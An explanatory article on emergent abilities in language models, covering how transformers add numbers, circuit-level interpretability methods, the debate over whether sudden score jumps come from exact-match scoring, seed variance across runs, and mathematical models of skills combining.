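# Emergent abilities in neural networks and the circuits that produce them

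## What jumps, what a circuit is, and what it means to compute addition

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Some abilities appear suddenly as networks get larger. In a series of language models of increasing size, the smaller ones fail at some tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, that the larger ones can do. An ability that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones of the same kind is called an emergent ability. Abilities can also appear suddenly during a single training run, when a network fails at a task for thousands of steps and then learns it within a short stretch. One explanation for both kinds of jump is that smaller internal mechanisms form first and the ability appears when they connect.

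Testing that explanation requires looking inside the network to establish what it computes and which of its parts do the computing. This work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it is hard even when the network is only adding 36 and 59.

AI safety researchers care about the answer for two reasons. First, they want to forecast abilities, because people keep discovering new capabilities in large models, including harmful ones, years after training, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Second, they want to know what a model does on inputs nobody has tested. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a finite set of tests cannot fully capture this, but that knowledge of the mechanism might. They list both kinds of prediction as unsolved.

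### How a transformer completes "36+59="

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Given "36+59=", a model that can add puts most of the probability on "95".

Models read text in pieces called tokens, and they differ in how they split numbers. In Meta's Llama 3.1, "36" is one token. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 give each digit its own token. To answer 36+59, such a model has to output the 9 of "95" before the 5, so it must account for the carry from 6+9 by the time it writes the first digit. The problem is simpler when each number is one token, because the input is then four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =.

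The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3), each of which adds something to it. The running total at each position, the embedding plus the output of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through these streams, so anything a late layer uses about the number 59 must be in the residual stream at some position.

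The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At the start, the residual stream at "=" holds nothing about 36 or 59. A head working at that position gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, and these weights are called its attention pattern. The head takes the weighted average of the residual streams at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at "=". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what it does with that information, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

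The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of neurons that handles each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and adds the result back to the stream. So heads can bring 36 and 59 to the equals sign, and neurons there can combine them. After the last layer, unembedding converts the stream at "=" into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. A transformer with no layers, only embedding and unembedding, could at best output whatever most often follows an equals sign.

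A part of the network can be an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in the residual stream, which is a weighted combination of the stream's numbers. Directions matter because a piece of information often isn't represented by a single neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Training, and the two kinds of jump

Before training, the weights are random. A number called the seed determines these starting values and the run's other random choices, so two runs that differ only in seed start with different weights and can end differently.

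The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "95" a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 90%, it is about 0.1. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers that average. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Pythia, a public family of language models used in much of this research, has 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

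Researchers use "emergence" for jumps across model sizes and for jumps within a training run. To look for a jump across sizes, someone trains, say, five models, each larger than the last, and plots the share of additions that each gets right at the end of training. Every point on that curve is a different network. A jump within a training run appears on a curve that follows a single network, with training steps along the horizontal axis. Evidence for one kind of jump is not automatically evidence for the other.

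Jumps across model sizes and jumps within a training run may still be related. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave Pythia models a repeated sequence to continue and looked for the first checkpoint at which each model ranked the right token highest. They had ten seeds for each size. Some of the smaller models never reached that point, but all ten did at 160 million parameters (weights) and at 410 million, and larger models reached it earlier on average. If this holds generally, jumps within runs could look like a jump across sizes when only the final checkpoints are compared, because the small models ran out of training before their jump or started from an unlucky seed.

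How sudden a jump looks also depends on how often the weights were saved. The probability of the right token rises sharply between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, but for most of the run checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a steady climb over those steps would look the same.

### Circuits and the assembly hypothesis

If a network's output changes abruptly, something inside it has presumably changed too, and researchers usually describe that change in terms of circuits. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation. The nodes are typically attention heads or MLPs, and an edge represents the flow of information from one node to another. For "36+59=", a circuit might contain the heads that carry the two numbers to the equals sign, the neurons that combine them, and the connections from those neurons to the output.

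Any collection of parts would satisfy that definition, so it needs a test of which collections matter. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two conditions. The circuit must still perform the task without the rest of the model, and deleting the circuit must make the model fail. The paper's example is a small model trained under a rule that forces nearly all weights to zero. The model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit for this task uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons, and a single attention operation. The neurons detect a quotation mark and distinguish single from double, and the attention operation copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the string.

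Ordinary networks can seldom be divided into separate circuits this cleanly. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that a circuit can match the full network well on average over a set of prompts but badly on individual ones. An "addition circuit" may therefore describe how the network handles additions on average but be wrong about a particular sum, such as 36+59.

The assembly hypothesis is that abilities jump because the parts of a circuit form separately, each is of little use for the task alone, and the ability arrives once they connect. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the general principle that complex abilities come from composing simpler ones "fundamental". The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. It relies on another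 head to do this. Baherwani and colleagues found such a pair in their repetition task, which requires both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that does the copying.

We can expect such a circuit to form late and then quickly because its parts depend on each other. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss. A head that brings 59 to the equals sign hardly lowers the loss on additions if no neuron there combines it with 36, and the neuron has nothing to combine until the head works. Training therefore strengthens each only weakly at best. Once both exist in rough form, an improvement in either makes the other more useful, and progress speeds up. This reasoning doesn't explain where the first rough versions come from.

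In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) defends an especially strong version, in which every part of a circuit is necessary and a model missing just one has none of the ability. Dong tested this on seven abilities in Pythia models of three sizes. Removing one part left a median of 17% of the ability, whereas 50% to 83% would be expected if a partial circuit gave partial ability. Removing a randomly chosen head outside the circuit left the ability intact.

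That is good evidence that a circuit, once formed, needs all its parts. It is weaker evidence about how the circuit formed, since parts that are all necessary at the end could also have developed together. Dong's full account is also more limited than the slogan. In it, parts that are useful for something else form early, and the all-or-nothing rule applies only to the slow final step.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers a rival picture, based on small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The networks first memorise their training examples and much later, apparently all at once, begin to answer new ones correctly. But the mechanism for adding grows gradually inside them, and they then shed what they had memorised. In this case the score rises suddenly although the mechanism has been strengthening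 for a long time, and there need be no moment when finished parts connect.

### Which function, which algorithm, which parts

Calling something an addition circuit assumes that the network adds. That assumption runs together three separate questions.

One is which function the network computes, a function being simply the mapping from inputs to outputs. Ordinary addition is a candidate. So is addition modulo *n*, which keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. Another candidate is a mapping that agrees with ordinary addition for small numbers and goes wrong for larger ones. The running example cannot tell these apart:

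| Input | Ordinary sum | Sum modulo 100 | Sum modulo 113 | A sum correct only up to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 48+57 | 105 | 5 | 105 | something else |
| 70+60 | 130 | 30 | 17 | something else |

Someone who tested only pairs with sums below 100 would see four perfect adders.

The algorithm is the series of steps by which the network gets from input to output. Children learn column addition. To add 36 and 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. A lookup table instead stores 95 under the pair (36, 59). A full table for numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, while a table of digit pairs needs only 100 but also requires some way to handle the carry.

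Rotation is less familiar. It represents a number as an angle on a circle with a fixed period. On a circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so the number 36 lands at 216 degrees (three full turns and six tenths of another) and 59 lands at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180, and 180 degrees is where 5 sits. That gives the last digit. A second circle, of period 100, puts 36 at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4; the total is 342 degrees, the position of 95. A network can carry this out with sines and cosines, using identities such as

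cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

so it needs only the sine and cosine of each number's angle and a way to multiply them. The small networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* add by rotation. Nobody had designed them to, and Sharkey and colleagues cite the case as a warning against expecting networks to solve a problem as people would.

The function being computed rules out some algorithms but doesn't determine which one is used. A circle of period 10 cannot produce ordinary sums by itself, because 5 and 15 are the same point on it. But for two-digit numbers, column addition, a complete lookup table and a circle of period 200 all give the same answers, so a perfect score doesn't show which of them a network uses.

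The remaining question is which parts of the network perform the computation. The same column addition could be done by a few neurons in one layer or spread over many layers, and its location could differ between networks trained from different random seeds. A network may also run several procedures in parallel. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on the same prompt, using one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum.

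### Four ways to examine a network

Ablation removes a part of the model, for example by setting the output of one head to zero or to its average over many prompts. The experimenter then runs "36+59=" again. If the model no longer answers "95", the head mattered, though the test does not show what it contributed. If the model still answers "95", the head may still have mattered, because other parts sometimes compensate for a missing one.

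In activation patching, the experimenter replaces the values of one part of the model with those from another run. For example, the experimenter can save one head's output at the equals sign in "36+52=" (answer 88) and insert it into the run on "36+59=" (answer 95). If the model's output moves from 95 towards 88, that head carries something that distinguishes 52 from 59. The experiment reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the 36. The inserted values can also come from another checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from just after a jump, put them into the checkpoint just before it, and recovered most of the missing performance.

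Probing examines a network's activity without changing the computation. The experimenter records the residual stream at the equals sign for thousands of additions, labels each addition by whether its ones digits produce a carry, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the recording. High accuracy means information about the carry is present at that point, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the output.

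An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm, which researchers must first write out with its intermediate variables, such as the carry. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with 17+25, where the carry is 1, and 30+47, where it is 0. If the carry in 17+25 is changed to 0, column addition gives 32 instead of 42. Researchers make the same change in the network by taking the values along the directions thought to hold the carry in the run on 30+47 and patching only those into the run on 17+25. If the network also outputs 32, that supports the proposal. The same patch into 36+59 should give 85 instead of 95. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. The test is stricter than ordinary patching because the algorithm has to predict the exact wrong answer.

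Even so, a network can pass this test without using the variable. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a pair of directions in Llama 3.1 8B that let them manipulate the carry in this way. When they ablated both directions, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They argue that the patch had linked two directions that the model keeps separate, one that separates inputs with a carry from inputs without one and another that shifts the answer by ten. They grant that other parts of the model might have compensated for the ablation, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that Llama's own method of adding doesn't use those directions.

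## Score curves across model sizes

The first evidence that abilities emerge came from plots of test scores against model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these plots and defined emergent abilities in the way later work adopted. The score for an emergent ability stays near the level expected from guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. No one could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

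Arithmetic was a prominent case. Researchers tested models on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Each prompt contained two solved problems followed by a new one, and the models received no further training, a method called few-shot prompting. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On four- and five-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the largest size, 175 billion parameters.

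These thresholds depend on which sizes somebody happened to train. The table sets several jumps beside the next smaller model of the same family.

| Test | Models | Largest size near chance | Next size, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion |
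| TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion |

GPT-3 had no model size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its curve for five-digit addition would look the same whether the ability appeared at 14 billion, at 170 billion, or gradually in between.

Factors other than size also affect which tasks a model can do. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and splitting numbers into digits as possible reasons. The cause of a failure can also be hard to diagnose. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test because of its architecture or training objective, but the largest PaLM later passed it without the changes they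 had proposed.

Many of these curves came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 researchers at 132 institutions. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of them, summarises their finding that tasks requiring knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while tasks with several steps or brittle scoring showed breakthroughs. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They judged that performance improved smoothly on 58 tasks and suddenly on 67, and that no model of the time did better than guessing on 45. The other 40 fitted none of these categories, mostly because scores were unrelated to model size.

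Their sorting gives little support to the idea that multi-step tasks are the ones that jump. Logical reasoning tasks jumped no more often than others. Arithmetic tasks jumped less often than most, which surprised the researchers, and all five versions of a "simple arithmetic" task improved smoothly.

### How exact-match scoring makes a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the scoring. Arithmetic tests commonly use exact match, under which an answer earns 1 if every digit is right and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that a model gets any one digit right, and assume that a mistake in one digit makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The model then gets an *n*-digit answer wholly right with probability

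*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

For a five-digit answer, a per-digit accuracy *p* of 0.5 gives a whole-answer accuracy of about 0.03, *p* = 0.9 gives 0.59 and *p* = 0.99 gives 0.95.

Model size enters through the loss on a digit, *L* = −log *p*, which gives *p* = e^(−*L*) and *p*ⁿ = e^(−*nL*). In many experiments the loss falls as a power law in the number of weights *N*:

*L* = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative. To see what this does to a score, take four invented models whose loss per digit falls to a third with every tenfold increase in size.

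| Relative size | Loss per digit | Digits right | Five-digit answers right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.01% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.067 | 94% | 72% | 0.3 |

Someone who grades whole answers would conclude that the two smaller models can hardly add and that the third can, while someone who counts wrong digits would see steady improvement. Small tests increase this contrast because the smallest model would almost always score zero on 100 problems, even though it gets about one answer in 8,000 right.

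Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Their exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. By that measure, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ⁿ predicts.

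The geometric fall is useful evidence because the formula assumes that digit errors are independent, which the researchers concede is false. Sums have carries, and one wrong carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster, whole answers are right more often than *p*ⁿ, and the curve bends less sharply. The formula was still close enough in these data. But the data cover only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the smooth curve is as thinly sampled in that range as the jump was.

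They also checked all of BIG-bench with an automatic test that compares a task's total improvement with its typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of jumps that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% were on two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, since most jumps would then fall under them whatever their cause.

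In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image classifiers whose accuracy grew smoothly with size, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that emergent abilities are impossible.

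### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's score jumped, the loss was already falling at model sizes where the score was still near chance, which fits the account of Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also bent at the size where the score began to jump. Wei and colleagues found that jumps on written-answer tasks also appeared under metrics that give partial credit. This is weak evidence, because the metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare word sequences in the output with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that small changes in the error rate can sharply change both scores.

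For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss (the average loss on the text a model learns from) instead of size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

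On eight datasets the score improved from the start. On the other four it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong grade with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any amount. The flat stretch remained, so a cut-off in the scoring cannot be the whole explanation, at least on those two tests. Because the climb is gradual, "threshold" describes these curves better than "leap".

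Du and colleagues also point out that the Brier score can improve while a model is still guessing. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on an option picked at random averages 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is also guessing. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models give less extreme probabilities. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could therefore come from less confident guessing.

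Another reply accepts the smooth curves but denies that they matter. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's view that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. The article also gives the case for partial credit, which is that 376 seems much closer to the sum of 100 and 278 than −9.34 does. The two sides mostly disagree about what to call an ability. A person who needs correct sums gains a great deal when a model goes from 3% to 95% correct, even if *p* rose smoothly.

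The smooth quantity helps forecast the score only if the score can be calculated from it. For addition, the formula *p*ⁿ gives the score, but for most tasks no such formula is known. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted in the article, objects that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict when a metric will improve abruptly. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei adds that developers do not specify these abilities in advance, since they train the model only to predict the next word.

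### Many seeds at each size

Most scaling curves rest on a single trained network at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each size on their main task, addition, each with a different random seed. The networks wrote each answer starting from the last digit and had hints marking each digit's position. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so a network could pass only if it generalised to longer numbers. They varied depth (1 to 12 layers) and width (1 to 12 attention heads per layer) separately.

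At many model sizes, the runs' scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. Larger networks scored in the high cluster more often. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

An invented example shows how this produces an apparent threshold. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many seeds rises evenly, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. The most common score is 5% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. A lab that trains one network per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could fall between any two adjacent sizes, and a 39% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as size increases.

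Using the same seed at every size does not help, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Zhao and colleagues showed this on a second task, counting from one number up to another, with 250 seeds per size. They trained on sequences of up to 30 and tested on 60. With the same data and training settings, one seed gave a sharp jump across sizes and another gave an almost straight line.

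The addition task also had a real threshold, well below the size at which most runs succeed. Highly successful adders appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, no single-layer network could handle the longer sequences, however wide it was, although all were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on.

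In their counting results, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The average dipped because runs became less likely to score at least 50%. Among the runs that did, accuracy kept improving with width.

To check whether exact-match scoring caused the two humps, they rescored each addition by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the humps remained. This score is still severe because one bad digit determines it, so a reader could reasonably want a gentler one.

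Training a large language model from scratch 80 times costs too much, so the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce an answer in multiple-choice form. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above the guessing level. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reliably reached that level with 10% MMLU.

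The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, where a distribution with a single peak would look this divided with a probability below 0.001. But these runs reset the top of a trained model instead of training a new one, and they divide mainly by whether they learnt the answer format. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work, think that learning the format generally causes the jump in MMLU scores. The curves of Du and colleagues fit this poorly. Their 12 datasets included RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and scores on it improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the flat stretch on MMLU to harder questions.

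In a third experiment, small models learnt to turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should find the sentence's main verb and produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that instead moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the main-verb rule. With three layers, the 80 runs clustered around 70% on the test. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

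Given these experiments, it is hard to identify a threshold from a curve with one run per size. The jumps are still real, because a network in the high hump has an ability that a network in the low hump lacks. Baherwani and colleagues connect such differences between seeds to attention patterns that only some networks have learnt.

### Predicting task scores from smaller models

Before paying to train a large model, developers can often predict its loss from smaller models, but its task scores are harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple curve linked a model's score to its loss on held-out text for 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, forecasts could fail because scores jumped suddenly, were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, or went up and down.

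The pattern for a given task also varied. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores for one research group's models rose and fell, while scores for another's followed a clean curve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's scores showed no trend because its models' losses spanned too narrow a range.

More flexible forecasters do better on average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But a forecaster can have a low average error and still miss the jumps. If it was 60 points off on one task and perfect on the other 65, its mean error would be below 1 point.

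Many of these methods assume that a model's loss determines what it can do. Du and colleagues found this, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a later result that it holds as long as the training data stay the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, and attempts the easier task of ranking models. The seed experiments also count against a strict version of the assumption. Across the 80 runs in Zhao and colleagues' language-model experiments, training loss had a smooth distribution with one peak, while MMLU scores fell into clusters. Near a threshold, loss may determine only how likely a model is to have an ability.

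Forecasts based on small models can also be misleading because small models are hard to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on models of 4 million to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They measured loss, but the same problem on a task curve would make small models look less capable than they are and exaggerate the rise. They also note that better metrics reduce the irregularity in task scores but don't remove it.

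### One curve, several possible mechanisms

These curves don't show what happens inside a network. A network that gets each digit right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, scores 59% on five-digit sums. A network that always gets the same 59% of sums right and the rest wrong, perhaps because it mishandles certain carries, has the same score. Their wrong answers would distinguish the two networks, but either could be using a lookup table, rotation or column addition.

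The formula *p*ⁿ also does not identify the mechanism, because it takes the digit accuracy *p* as given. That accuracy could rise because one mechanism gets steadily stronger, or because more of the necessary parts are in place. The same multiplication applies when an ability needs *n* different skills at once instead of *n* correct digits.

Scores across seeds can form two humps because networks with a missing part fail and complete ones succeed, as the assembly hypothesis would predict. They can also form two humps when each group of networks has learnt something complete but different. In the grammar experiment, the networks that scored 0% had learnt a rule and applied it consistently, but it was the wrong rule for English.

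## Mathematical models of parts combining into a jump

A score that counts only fully correct answers can jump because several digits have to be right at once. An ability could jump for a similar reason if it needs several skills at once. Researchers have built a mathematical model of this idea and three competing models. In the first of these competing models, a network collects separate skills one at a time; in the second, scattered facts suddenly link up; in the third, a general method replaces memorised answers. All four models can produce a jump, but they differ in what happens inside the network beforehand.

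### Skills that multiply

Suppose a task needs three skills that succeed or fail independently. As with digits, the success rate for the whole task is the product of the three skills' rates. If each skill works 20% of the time, the task succeeds 0.8% of the time. At 50% per skill, the task rate is 12.5%, and at 90% it is 72.9%. Raising every skill from 20% to 50% adds about 12 percentage points to the task rate, while raising every skill from 50% to 90% adds about 60.

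Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, add time to this picture. In their model a network either has a skill or lacks it, learns each missing skill with probability *p* at every training step, and never forgets one. After *t* steps, the chance that it has all *n* skills is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, half of all training runs have a single skill after about 69 steps, all of three skills after 157, and all of ten after 269, so the wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. Okawa and colleagues describe the rise as sharper when more skills are involved, which is true relative to the length of the wait, but the rise takes more steps. The share of successful runs climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 10 and 229 with one skill, and between steps 157 and 454 with ten. The formula describes an average over many runs,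 whereas in any single run the ability appears in one step, when the model learns the last skill.

To test the idea, they trained a diffusion model (a type of image generator) on circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training data contained only four of the eight combinations. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the data, but until the tenth it made nearly everything red, the majority colour. By about the twentieth pass, it could draw blue objects in unseen combinations that differed from a training combination in only one property. At about the fortieth, it could suddenly draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

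Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that an image had the right shape, colour and size, and the researchers multiplied these to get the score for the small blue triangle. When they combined the same probabilities additively, the score rose smoothly. The separate curves for each attribute are better evidence. They show that colour was the main attribute the network had yet to learn, which fits the version of the model in which a last skill completes the set. In a follow-up with photographs of faces, the pattern held only partly, since the network mastered one unseen combination before the combinations in its training data.

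*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) derives competence at combined skills without assuming that failures are independent. In its mathematical model, each piece of text requires *k* skills drawn at random, and multiple-choice questions test whether a language model has understood the text. Competence at a skill is the share of correct answers on texts that require it. Because the texts mix skills at random, Arora and Goyal can prove that most skills have an error rate not far above the average, whichever texts the language model gets wrong. The proof works only if each text requires enough skills, and it gives no guarantee if, for example, the language model errs on 10% of texts and each text requires only two skills.

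They combine this with an empirical rule that a tenfold increase in model size and data roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss. After one such increase, the guarantee for pairs of skills is as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. After two increases, it extends to groups of four, and after three, to groups of eight. Multiplying the success rates of individual skills gives the same pattern when errors are rare. Two skills with 95% success rates give about 90% for the pair, and halving each error rate brings the pair back to about 95%.

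So combined skills lag behind single ones but need not jump, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory also explains how models can be competent at combinations of skills that never occurred in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ordered groups of eight, far more than any training set could contain.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly with size even though some abilities jump. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain both facts together. They propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns them in order of how often they help with prediction, and these frequencies follow a power law: skill number *k* helps on a share of tokens proportional to

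1/*k*^(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If the loss on a token is *b* without the relevant skill and *a* with it, a network with the *n* most useful skills has an average loss of about

*a* + *c*/*n*^α,

where *c* is another constant. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as a power law in size.

For example, let α = 1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The most common skill covers 61% of tokens and the tenth covers 0.6%. The average loss is 0.39 for a network with one skill, 0.058 with ten and 0.006 with a hundred. Learning the tenth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.006, too little to notice on a plot, but it lowers the loss on the tokens that need that skill from 1 to 0.

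Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, each of which required the network to determine whether three particular positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. In small networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell as a power law. The experiment shows that a smooth curve can consist of jumps, but not that language has this structure, because the researchers built the separate subtasks into the task.

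Real text fitted the model less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several. The model can explain this if most tokens draw on many quanta, each of which helps a little. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

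They then looked for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the weights in similar ways. Some groups resembled skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Based on how Pythia's loss falls with size, the theory predicts that group sizes should follow a power law with exponent −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and found this encouraging. But the support is weak, because the exponent is −(α + 1) and α is the quantity that matters. The predicted α is 0.08, while the measured α is 0.24 and could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44 even with the minimum uncertainty.

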